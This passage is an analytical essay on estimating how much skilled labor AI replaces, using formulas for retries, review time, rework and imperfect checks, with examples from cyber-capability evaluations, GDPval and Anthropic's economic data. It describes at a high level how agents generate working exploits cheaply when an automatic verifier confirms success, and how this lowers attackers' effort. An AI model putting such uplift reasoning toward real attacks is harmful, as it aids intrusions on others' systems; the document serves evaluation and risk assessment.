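# How Failed Attempts, Retries and Human Checking Change Estimates of the Labor AI Replaces

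## What a labor-substitution estimate counts

A labor-substitution estimate measures how much human working time it would have taken to produce the same result as an AI system. Economists make such estimates for office work. Security analysts make them for hacking, to gauge how much skilled labor a model could supply to an attacker or a defender. The estimate depends heavily on what happens to failed attempts and who has to identify them.

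Suppose a security task takes an expert 10 hours, and a model succeeds at it on 3 attempts in 10. An analyst who looks only at a success can report 10 hours replaced. Averaging over all attempts gives 3 hours replaced per attempt (10 × 0.3). But if a person has to spend 4 hours checking each attempt to find out whether it succeeded, and then does the task by hand when it failed, each task takes 4 hours of checking plus, seven times in ten, another 10 hours of work. The average is 11 hours, one hour more than the expert would need without the model.

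The numbers are invented but not outlandish. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

### The terms, in the example's numbers

The 10 hours is the *human baseline time*, the time a skilled person needs to do the task without AI. This figure is less certain than it looks. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and used expert guesses for the rest. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from hacking competitions, and its results changed with the share of top human teams that counted as "experts".

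The 3 in 10 is the *per-attempt success rate*, written p, which is the share of single, independent tries at a task that succeed. A *time horizon* combines p with the baseline. It is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes when the model was allowed 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and the unit in which AI companies bill). A model still fails one in five attempts at tasks as long as its 80% horizon, and the horizon doesn't measure how long it takes to spot those failures.

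The *check* is whatever determines whether an output is accepted. It may be a test, another model, a person, or a captured flag, which is a secret string hidden in the target of a security exercise. Producing the string proves the break-in. When a person does the checking, the *review time* is the time they need to judge one output, which is 4 hours in the example. *Triage* is security teams' term for the human work of deciding which reported findings are real and how serious they are.

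If the model presents all ten attempts as finished, seven of them are *false positives*, outputs that someone presents or accepts as correct but that are wrong. The *valid share* (also called precision), the fraction of submitted or accepted outputs that are correct, is then 30%. If a reviewer catches only five of the seven, three of the five accepted outputs are correct, and the valid share among them rises to 60%. The time the team spends repairing or redoing the five rejected outputs is *rework*. The two mistakes the reviewer missed are *escaped errors*, which someone has to deal with later, often someone else. Escaped errors make the labor savings look larger than they are. The ten tasks now take 40 hours of review and 50 of rework, a total of 90 hours compared with 100 without AI, but this apparent saving of ten hours leaves out the time needed to deal with the two escaped errors.

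*Gross labor saved* is the baseline time of the work the model completed. Both the 10-hour and the 3-hour figures are gross. *Net labor saved* is the human baseline time minus all human time spent on setup, supervision, review and rework. In the example, it is minus one hour with a careful reviewer. The *break-even success rate* is the per-attempt success rate at which net labor saved is zero. Here it is 40%, because the model must save four hours of work on average to offset the four hours of review.

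The example leaves out setup time, which favors the AI. One team in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* reported 17 hours of development on its agent (a model running in a loop with tools), and another had put about 500 hours into its own. Those 500 hours add 50 hours per task if the agent does ten tasks, but only three minutes per task if it does ten thousand.

The clearest example of the gap between gross and net estimates comes from outside security. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, found that experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version of it. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert when only the model's running time was counted. It was only 1.12 times faster once the estimate included expert review and the time to redo every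 task on which graders did not prefer the model's work. The same adjustments turned the older GPT-4o's 327-fold advantage into a loss. Both models are long out of date, and the rule for redoing work was harsh, since graders rated many of GPT-5's losing outputs as usable. However, the estimates also left out catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the advantage.

### At least one success in k tries

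A model can try again, so analysts often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3, a model usually fails on a single attempt, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Pass@k does not identify which attempt succeeded. A captured flag does, without human checking. If a reviewer needs four hours per attempt, checking all ten takes 40 hours, for a task an expert could have finished in 10.

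The formula also holds only if the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If the 30% is an average over ten tasks, of which the model always solves three and never solves the other seven, ten tries at each would leave the score at 30%. Dependence can also improve the odds of success. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional who sees a bad output will adjust the instructions, so a later try probably has a better chance than the one before.

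### Why analysts want hours

Threat analysts tend to describe attackers by what they can put into an operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND, use five levels of "operational capacity", taken over from an earlier RAND study:

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
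| OC1 | 1, with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable in security | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100, from a variety of relevant professions | a year | up to $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of the public state of the art | years | up to $1 billion |

A benchmark score does not fit anywhere in this table, but hours do. If "several weeks" means four and "several months" means three, the lone professional at OC2 has about 160 working hours and the criminal group at OC3 about 4,800. Someone who credits a model with 10 hours per task will conclude that 464 tasks close the gap. At 3 hours per task it takes about 1,550, and at minus one hour no number of tasks is enough. (Hours alone would not make a lone hacker into a syndicate anyway, because the levels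 also differ in infrastructure and access.)

The boundary between levels is moving. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) describes capture-the-flag challenges that both novices and technically trained people found very hard when they had eight hours and an August 2025 chatbot. Users with no security expertise can solve all of them with newer agents.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the general case for this kind of accounting in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it drastically reduces the effort needed for attack stages that used to demand time and rare skill, and they list success rate and time to completion among the things to measure. To identify these stages, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what a median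 colleague would need to repeat well-known attacks such as Stuxnet and WannaCry without AI.

### Hours, dollars and the clock

Those experts estimated human-days and direct expenses separately. Rodriguez and colleagues then converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. This makes stages easy to compare, but the dollar figure depends on the assumed salary as well as the amount of labor. A group that pays its people $50,000 a year would need just as many days but spend a tenth as much on wages.

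Money can also substitute for staff. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats an attacker's finances as a separate dimension, citing AISI's finding that larger token budgets go with higher success rates on cyber tasks. To some extent, then, an attacker can buy a higher p without hiring anybody. AISI's runs were cheap, averaging about $10 each with a limit of 50 million tokens, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

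Elapsed time is a separate measure from labor. Suppose the ten attempts in the example run side by side and finish in an hour, and each goes to a different reviewer. The answer arrives after 5 hours instead of 10, but the work takes 40 hours of labor instead of 10. Public claims tend to mix the two measures. Palo Alto Networks, a security company quoted in Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, credited frontier models with a full year's worth of penetration testing effort in under three weeks. This compares a year of labor with three weeks of elapsed time. The year is also a gross figure, since the claim doesn't account for any hours the company's staff spent on setup and triage.

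Hindsight distorts dollar figures the same way it distorts hours. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the run that found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50. They add that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because the run was one of about a thousand that together cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Quoting only the $50 leaves out the other runs, just as reporting 10 hours replaced because one attempt worked leaves out the other attempts.

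### Does unreliable output save work or move it?

One view is that unreliable output shifts work from doing tasks to checking them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that "human verification bandwidth" limits an economy full of AI agents. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. As the gap between these costs widens, agents can do more work than people can check, and only the work that somebody can verify is reliably worth having. They attribute the early adoption of AI for chat, images and short pieces of code to people's ability to judge the results in seconds. Their model is theoretical and assumes that the cost of verification changes slowly.

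*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) traces this worry to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation." Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating a process leaves people with its hardest parts, erodes the skills they need for those parts, and gives them monitoring work, which they do badly. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which covers AI in regulated firms, a reviewer must read 100% of a tool's output when the tool gives no signal of its confidence, because the reviewer has no basis for skipping anything. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence reduced that share to 49%.

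The opposing view comes largely from people who write exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into control over a machine). They argue that because attempts cost little, a low success rate matters little wherever a machine can recognize success. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Sean Heelan (2026) expects token throughput to become the limit on what a state or criminal group can do, "and not the number of hackers they employ". His two conditions are that an agent can search for solutions without human help and that it has a fast, accurate verifier that also needs no human.

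His own experiment met both. Agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. In one version, the exploit had to open a command shell. The test program listened on a network port, ran the interpreter and sent it a shell command to connect back to that port. QuickJS cannot make network connections in normal use, so a connection proved that the exploit worked. The agents built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios, and a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $30. With that check and price, ten attempts in the opening example cost $300, the chance of at least one success is 97%, and nobody reads the failures. Net labor saved rises from minus one hour to about 9.7 hours, not counting setup time.

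Thomas Ptacek, who worked for 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, makes a similar argument in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). He describes how Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic uses a short script to prompt the model to find a vulnerability, once for each source file, and then gives each report back to the model to check whether the flaw is exploitable. Ptacek puts the pipeline's success rate at almost 100%.

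The two schools disagree about using AI to check AI's work. Catalini and colleagues say it creates false confidence, because a model that shares the blind spots of the model that did the work will pass its mistakes. Much of this disagreement goes away when the check does not rely on a model's opinion. For memory bugs, Carlini and colleagues use Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory access while a program runs, and all 112 bugs they had sent to Firefox with an earlier model proved real. By contrast, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes the unvalidated AI reports that flooded bug bounty programs in 2025. But a crash does not show how serious a bug is. Anthropic still sends its most severe findings to professional human triagers before it tells the software's maintainers, a step that an attacker who needs only one working exploit can skip.

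So the dispute is mostly about how much work can be checked automatically, and how much human time that work still takes. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), human effort on a routine task of size E whose output a machine cannot check grows as c × E, where c is the human effort needed to review each unit of work (0.4 in the opening example). If the task is also novel, effort grows as (ν + c) × E, where ν is the share of the work that is new and that a person therefore has to specify. Automatic checks reduce c but not ν, because recognizing a right answer doesn't help a person decide what to ask for.

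Heelan distinguishes developing an exploit offline, where an agent can fail any number of times, from breaking into a live network, moving through it and staying there, where one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the operation. Success on a live network may be easy to recognize, but that helps very little when the agent has only one try. With k = 1, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 has a 30% chance of success.

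## Formulas that subtract failures, review and rework

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have published formulas that turn a success rate into an estimate of time saved. Anthropic multiplies the time saving by the success rate. OpenAI's GDPval paper counts the time a person spends trying the model, reviewing the output, perhaps trying again, and doing the task by hand if no output is acceptable. For the 10-hour task in the opening example, a formula like Anthropic's gives the gross saving of 3 hours, and one like GDPval's gives the net loss of 1 hour.

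### Multiplying by the success rate

Anthropic used 100,000 anonymized conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service. For each task, Claude estimated how long a professional would need without AI and how long the task took with AI. These estimates are rough. On 1,000 software tickets with tracked times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

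The researchers then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. They calculated each task's gain as the logarithm of the ratio of time without AI to time with it. They weighted each task by its share of working time and each occupation by its share of US wages, and assigned zero gain to tasks that were not in the sample. They estimated that labor productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points per year if the whole economy adopted AI of that generation over ten years. Anthropic warned that it could not see the time people spent outside the chat, including on checking Claude's work.

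Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, repeated the exercise with a million chat conversations and a million transcripts from the API, the interface through which customers' own software calls the model. All were from one week in November 2025. This time they added a success rate. Claude read each transcript and assessed whether it had completed the task, which gave success rates of 67% in chat and 49% on the API.

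This evidence about success is thin. The team compared the chat classifier with a human researcher on a small set of transcripts whose users had sent feedback, and tested the API version on internal and synthetic data. They describe the measures as directionally accurate, not exact. A transcript also usually ends before anyone has used the result, so a task could still count as a success even if someone found a mistake a week later. On the API, Claude had access to only a single request and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session.

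Appel and colleagues multiplied each task's gain by its success rate before adding up the gains. They also tried a version with bottlenecks, in which tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain for the whole job. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. The strength of this effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily workers can shift effort between tasks. The unadjusted estimate corresponds to σ = 1.

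| Added US productivity growth, points per year | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Multiplied by success rate | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Multiplied by success rate, with bottlenecks (σ = 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Bottlenecks from slow tasks lower the estimates to between 0.7 and 0.9 even without a success discount, so failure matters much less once they are included. If workers can instead move easily into the work that AI speeds up (σ = 1.5), the estimates without the discount rise to between 2.2 and 2.6.

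### What the multiplication leaves out

The discount lowers the estimate less than it seems to, partly because it applies to logarithms. The average chat task in the January report would take a person 3.1 hours alone and took 15.4 minutes with Claude, a 12-fold speedup. Multiplying the logarithm of 12 by 0.67 leaves a speedup of about 5.3. But suppose a worker has 100 such tasks, Claude succeeds on 67, and the worker does the other 33 by hand. The total falls from 310 hours to about 120, a speedup of 2.6. Counting the 15 minutes spent on each failed conversation lowers the speedup to 2.4.

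Logarithms are standard for estimating economy-wide growth, where people do more of whatever has become cheap. But adding up the hours is the right way to estimate how much skilled labor a model replaces on a fixed list of tasks.

The other omission is the time lost to failed attempts. Appel and colleagues argue that scaling the gain by the success rate is about right if a task consists of sub-tasks and workers use AI only on those where it works. Workers would then have to know in advance where the model will fail, and they probably do to some extent. API requests in the sample had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 3.5 hours, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in use that week, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours on a fixed set of software tasks from the research group METR. One explanation is that users choose tasks they expect to work. If so, the observed rate would overstate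 success on tasks nobody had chosen for the model, such as those set by a benchmark or an attacker.

Later editions of the Index, which was last updated on June 26, 2026, have not revised the 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0 figures, so the published discount still describes the models of November 2025. In March, Anthropic (2026) still relied on Claude's own assessment of success. It found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or about 3 points more often within the same kind of task, so the success rate depends partly on who is using Claude. In June, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of about 9,700 users, of whom 86% said that AI made them faster, but the main text has no new productivity estimate.

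### Try, review, retry, then do it by hand

GDPval's formula includes the time spent checking whether the model's output is good enough. Let H be the human baseline time, M the model's running time, R the review time and w the win rate, the share of model outputs that an expert grader preferred to a human expert's work. The formula uses the win rate as the per-attempt success rate p.

The first round costs M + R whether or not it succeeds. A second round happens only if the first failed, which has probability 1 − w, and a third only if both failed, with probability (1 − w)^2. After n failed rounds, with probability (1 − w)^n, the person gives up on the model and spends H doing the task. The expected time is

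E[T_n] = (M + R) × [1 + (1 − w) + … + (1 − w)^(n−1)] + (1 − w)^n × H.

The bracket is a geometric series that adds up to (1 − (1 − w)^n)/w, so

E[T_n] = (M + R)(1 − (1 − w)^n)/w + (1 − w)^n × H.

For the 220 tasks in the benchmark's public subset, Patwardhan and colleagues put H, the time an expert takes to do a task, at 404 minutes. Experts reported their own times, and other experts checked them. R, the review time, was 109 minutes, the average time graders took when they first saw a task. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce an output and won 39% of the time. If the person tries the model once and does the task themselves when the output loses, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. If the person keeps trying until an output wins, the expected time is (4.5 + 109)/0.39, or about 291 minutes.

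| Model | Win rate | Speedup, model time only | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

The ranking by model time alone is the exact reverse of the ranking by total time. The dollar figures show the same pattern but favor the models slightly more. GPT-5's work was 474 times cheaper when counting only the model's bill, but 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries.

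### The break-even does not depend on retries

Subtracting the expected time from H gives the saving per task, and the result factors neatly:

H − E[T_n] = (1 − (1 − w)^n) × (H − (M + R)/w).

The left-hand factor is pass@n, which is always positive. The right-hand factor compares the time to do the task by hand with the average time it takes to get one acceptable output from the model. Only this factor can be negative, and n doesn't appear in it. The break-even win rate is therefore

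w = (M + R)/H,

which for GPT-5 is 113.5/404, or 28%, however many times the person is willing to retry.

Allowing more retries increases the time saved with a model that already saves time and the time lost with one that doesn't. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task with one try, 71 with two and 113 with no limit. GPT-4o loses 60 minutes with one try and 478 with no limit, because only one in eight of its outputs wins, so a person who keeps trying until one does has to read eight on average. The o4-mini model saves only 6 to 22 minutes.

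M is a machine's time, so it belongs in an estimate of elapsed time but not in one of human labor. Dropping it moves the break-even only from 28% to 27% here. M would matter more for a hacking agent that runs for a day, unless the person does something else while it runs.

In the opening example, where one try loses an hour, unlimited tries lose 3.3 hours. If capturing a flag is enough to confirm success, R drops to almost zero, the right-hand factor becomes H, and ten tries save the 9.7 hours given in the previous section. Multiplying hours by the success rate is also a special case of GDPval's formula, with one try and no time spent running or checking it. This shortcut is reasonable for tasks checked by a flag, but it overstates the savings when a person has to read the output.

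### When tasks differ or attempts fail together

The formula uses one win rate for every task and every try. Patwardhan and colleagues write it separately for each task but fill it in with averages, and this causes two problems.

Multiplying the average task length by the average failure rate underestimates the time spent redoing failed work, because win rates fall as tasks get longer. For example, if a 2-hour task has a 50% win rate and a 12-hour task has a 30% win rate, the averages are 7 hours and 40%, which imply 4.2 hours of redoing per task. Calculating the redoing time for each task separately and then averaging gives 4.7 hours.

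Retries cause a larger error when win rates differ between tasks. Suppose GPT-5's 39% is an average over two equally common kinds of task, with win rates of 68% and 10%, and that every task has the same H and R. One try still gives a speedup of 1.12. But a second try now lowers the saving from 44 minutes to 37, and a person who retries until the model succeeds spends an average of 651 minutes per task. That is a speedup of 0.62, while the formula gives 1.39. They spend nearly all the extra time reading failed attempts at the hard tasks. If the model always wins on 39% of tasks and never on the rest, a second try never succeeds and lowers the speedup from 1.12 to 0.94.

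Another try is worth making if the chance that the next output will succeed, *given that the earlier ones failed*, exceeds (M + R)/H. In the example with two kinds of task, that chance starts at 39%. After one failure it drops to 25%, below the break-even of 28%, because a failure suggests that the task is one of the hard ones.

The chance of success can also rise on a retry, because people correct their prompts after a bad output. GDPval suggests that its formula understates the time models save, both for this reason and because review gets faster with practice. If the chance of success were 25% on the first try and 50% on the second, the first try alone would lose 12 minutes on average, but allowing a second try after a failure would save 54. The break-even point is then no longer fixed, and a model that looks useless on single attempts may be worth using. GDPval did not measure success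 after feedback. It collected three separate outputs per prompt from each model, which could show how far failures cluster by task, but the published speedups use the average success rate.

Telling the tasks apart in advance saves more time than retrying. In the same example, a person who let the model try only the 68% tasks, once each, and did the others by hand would save about 81 minutes per task, averaged over all the tasks, compared with 44 minutes if the model tried every task once.

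### How much of a failed output is lost

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that the result also depends on assuming that every failed output requires a full redo. He keeps GDPval's other numbers and varies the time needed to fix a failure from zero to the full 404 minutes. The one-try speedup for GPT-5 is 1.12 with a full redo and 3.56 (404/113.5) if fixing failures takes no time. Lijo argues that nobody can narrow this range further without knowing how much work a failed output needs.

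GDPval includes ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs that Lijo does not use in his bounds. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate these outputs. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in about 23% the new rater preferred the model's version. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the expert's. If a person redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, at most 18% of all outputs would need redoing, and the one-try speedup would be about 2.2. Part of that speedup comes from accepting weaker work, so it doesn't represent a like-for-like replacement of the expert. The lower quality may matter a good deal in a client's report, but an attacker may not mind it in a phishing page.

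Lijo also warns against subtracting the same failure twice. He withdrew a benchmark he had proposed in April 2026 because it added the time for a full redo to measured completion times that already included it. With a 30% error rate, the benchmark understated the time saved by 30 percentage points. A success discount is appropriate for estimates of what a model could do, but not for timings of people who have already dealt with its failures.

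### The ceiling that review sets

Even a perfect model would only reach the upper bound of 3.56, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reading each output. If the model also answered instantly, the speedup would be 404/109, or about 3.7. Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, which holds that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. He quotes OpenAI's claim, in its announcement of GDPval, that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Even a 10-fold speedup would require cutting review from 109 minutes to about 36.

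Lijo's general version of the ceiling includes the time a person spends specifying the task. GDPval has no such term because its prompts come already written, with the relevant files. Half an hour of writing instructions would lower the ceiling from 3.56 to 2.8. Shorter instructions would save some of that time, but GPT-5's results got worse when the GDPval researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length.

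This much review would also greatly reduce the time savings in Anthropic's chat data. If checking took 27% of the baseline time, as in GDPval, the average 3.1-hour task would need 50 minutes of checking, which would lower the speedup with one try from 2.4 to about 1.5. That figure is pessimistic, because the 15-minute conversation may already include some of the checking, and many chat tasks probably need less scrutiny than a professional's deliverable.

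Anthropic's staff face the same limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and output per person has risen. This suggests that people get past the limit by not reading everything, which lowers R but lets more errors through.

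### How solid the inputs are

The 109 minutes is the time graders spent comparing unlabeled outputs, including one by a human expert. Reading several versions takes longer than reading one, but having a good answer alongside makes mistakes easier to spot, so it's hard to say which way this biases R.

The value of H is less certain than the formula suggests. The formula uses an average of 404 minutes, but the paper's summary statistics give a mean of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 tasks. With 569 minutes, the break-even falls to 20% and GPT-5's speedups rise to 1.24 with one try and 1.96 with repeated tries. The median task takes only 5 hours. If it needed the same 109 minutes of review, the break-even would be 38%, which GPT-5 would barely exceed.

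Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge further omissions. They count the time spent reviewing the model's work but not the human's, although a supervisor or the author would normally check that too. Adding 109 minutes of review to every human version raises GPT-5's speedups to 1.20 and 1.76. They also ignore the possibility that the human's work is inadequate. Both omissions understate the model's advantage, but leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, overstates it. Raters judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, or up to 2% of all its outputs. Because the formula has a reviewer catch every one, it excludes the harm from any that pass review.

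### Newer win rates

By April 2026 the win rates were far higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting ties as well as wins. The 2025 paper defines w in its formula as the share of outputs rated better than the expert's, which excludes ties. The numbers for GPT-4o fit that reading. Its win rate in the formula is 12.5%, while *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a news report reprinted by BusinessGhana, gives 13.7% for wins and ties together.

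Counting ties as successes makes more sense when estimating labor saved, because nobody has a reason to redo work that is as good as an expert's. With w = 0.849, GPT-5's running time and the 2025 values of H and R, the speedup is 2.3 with one try and 3.0 with repeated tries. If ties made up 10 of those 84.9 percentage points and a person redid the tied work, as the stricter definition implies, the speedups would be 1.9 and 2.7. Either way, GPT-5.5 is far above the break-even on office tasks. The same model completed AISI's simulated network attack in only 3 of 10 attempts, so a win rate on one kind of work doesn't predict success on another.

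The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark for later models, but its scores can't go into the formula because they don't show how often a model matches a human expert. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks players by their results against one another, with a DeepSeek model fixed at 1,600 points. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two.

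Further gains in win rate will not add much to the speedup. Going from GPT-5.5's 84.9% to 100% would raise the speedup with repeated tries from 3.0 to 3.56, while halving the review time at the current win rate would raise it to 5.8.

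## Repeated attempts when the check is imperfect

The formulas so far assume that the checker always judges outputs correctly. Real checks let some wrong outputs through, and each retry gives the model another chance to produce one. A model that needs many attempts may therefore have a wrong output accepted before it produces a correct one.

### Measuring pass@k from a sample

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k requires the true per-attempt success rate. An evaluator only has an observed rate, and putting that into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used the standard remedy, which they took from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues. The evaluator runs n attempts at a task, counts c successes, and asks how often a random draw of k of those attempts would contain no success. There are C(n, k) ways to draw k attempts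 from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 21 of these contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting 0.3 into the simple formula gives 83%. Ten attempts are very few, and the estimate is not very informative when k is close to n, since pass@10 would be 100% even with a single success.

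Evaluators calculate this separately for each task and then average, because treating all tasks as equally hard can cause a large error. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per try on 128 math problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

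### Correct answers that nobody can pick out

Brown and colleagues found that "coverage", their term for the share of tasks with at least one correct output, kept rising over thousands of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. The researchers checked solutions using each project's own software tests.

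The math word problems had no such check. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave at least one correct answer to 82.9% of 128 problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.44% within 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to select the right answer by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and by a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the method that improved most went from selecting a correct answer for 40.50% of problems to 41.41%. So after 10,000 attempts the model had produced a correct answer to 126 problems, but this method selected one for 53.

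Those models are long out of date, but the gap still affects any estimate of labor that uses pass@k. The score measures usable output only when a check can identify the successful attempt, as a captured flag does. Ordinary software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same code. For 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

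### The valid share of accepted outputs

Two rates describe a check: t, the share of correct outputs that it passes, and f, the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts with p = 10%, and the check passes every correct output (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%). It accepts all 100 correct outputs and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69% of what it accepts is valid. In general, a share pt of all attempts is correct and accepted, a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted, and

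valid share = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 1%, the same check accepts 10 correct outputs and about 50 wrong ones, and the valid share drops to 17%.

| Per-attempt success rate | Valid share (t = 1, f = 5%) | Average attempts per accepted output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 69% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 17% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 |

At p = 1%, it takes 100 attempts on average to get a correct output, but only about 17 to get an accepted one, so anyone who stops at the first accepted output will usually have a wrong one. For 90% of accepted outputs to be correct at this success rate, the check could pass only about one wrong output in 900.

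More attempts do not raise the valid share, which is the fraction of accepted outputs that are correct. Iyengar shows that if attempts are independent and the user picks an accepted output at random, the chance of ending up with a correct one equals the valid share multiplied by the chance that the check accepts at least one output. Only the second factor grows with the number of attempts. With p = 1% and 100 attempts, pass@100 is 63%, but the chance of ending up with a correct output is still 17%. In nearly all other cases, the user ends up with a wrong output that passed the check.

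### Why late successes are more often false

An output that first passes the check on the tenth attempt is less trustworthy than one that passes on the first, because a run of failures suggests a hard task, where p is low and a larger share of the outputs that pass are wrong. The two would be equally trustworthy if every task had the same p.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) model repeated attempts at easy and hard tasks, using figures they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on simple Python problems. Llama gets easy tasks (58% of the total) right 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time. The check passes every correct output and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, 84% of accepted outputs are correct. If the check rejects the first attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and an output accepted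 on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. This falls to 42% on the third attempt and eventually settles at 37%, the rate for hard tasks alone. It would fall to zero if Llama could never solve the hard tasks.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *Mining or Synthesis?*. If nothing is known in advance about how often a model solves a task, and exactly one of N attempts passes the check, the expected chance that the passing attempt is wrong rises with N.

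They also tested the idea by having Qwen3-8B answer math problems up to eight times each. An automatic check compared its final answers with the answer key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail. Three mathematics PhDs then graded 100 passing responses from each group without knowing which group the responses came from.

| Share of passing responses judged false | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
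|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 responses per group, the step from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large to be chance. These rates are probably higher than in most practical uses. The AI judges were told to count a right answer with unsound reasoning as false, and the mathematicians seem to have applied a similar standard. That standard makes sense for training data, which was the purpose of the study, but an attacker with a working exploit doesn't care how the model arrived at it. The two AI judges found the same trend as the mathematicians but missed at least half of the false passes.

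### When more attempts reduce net value

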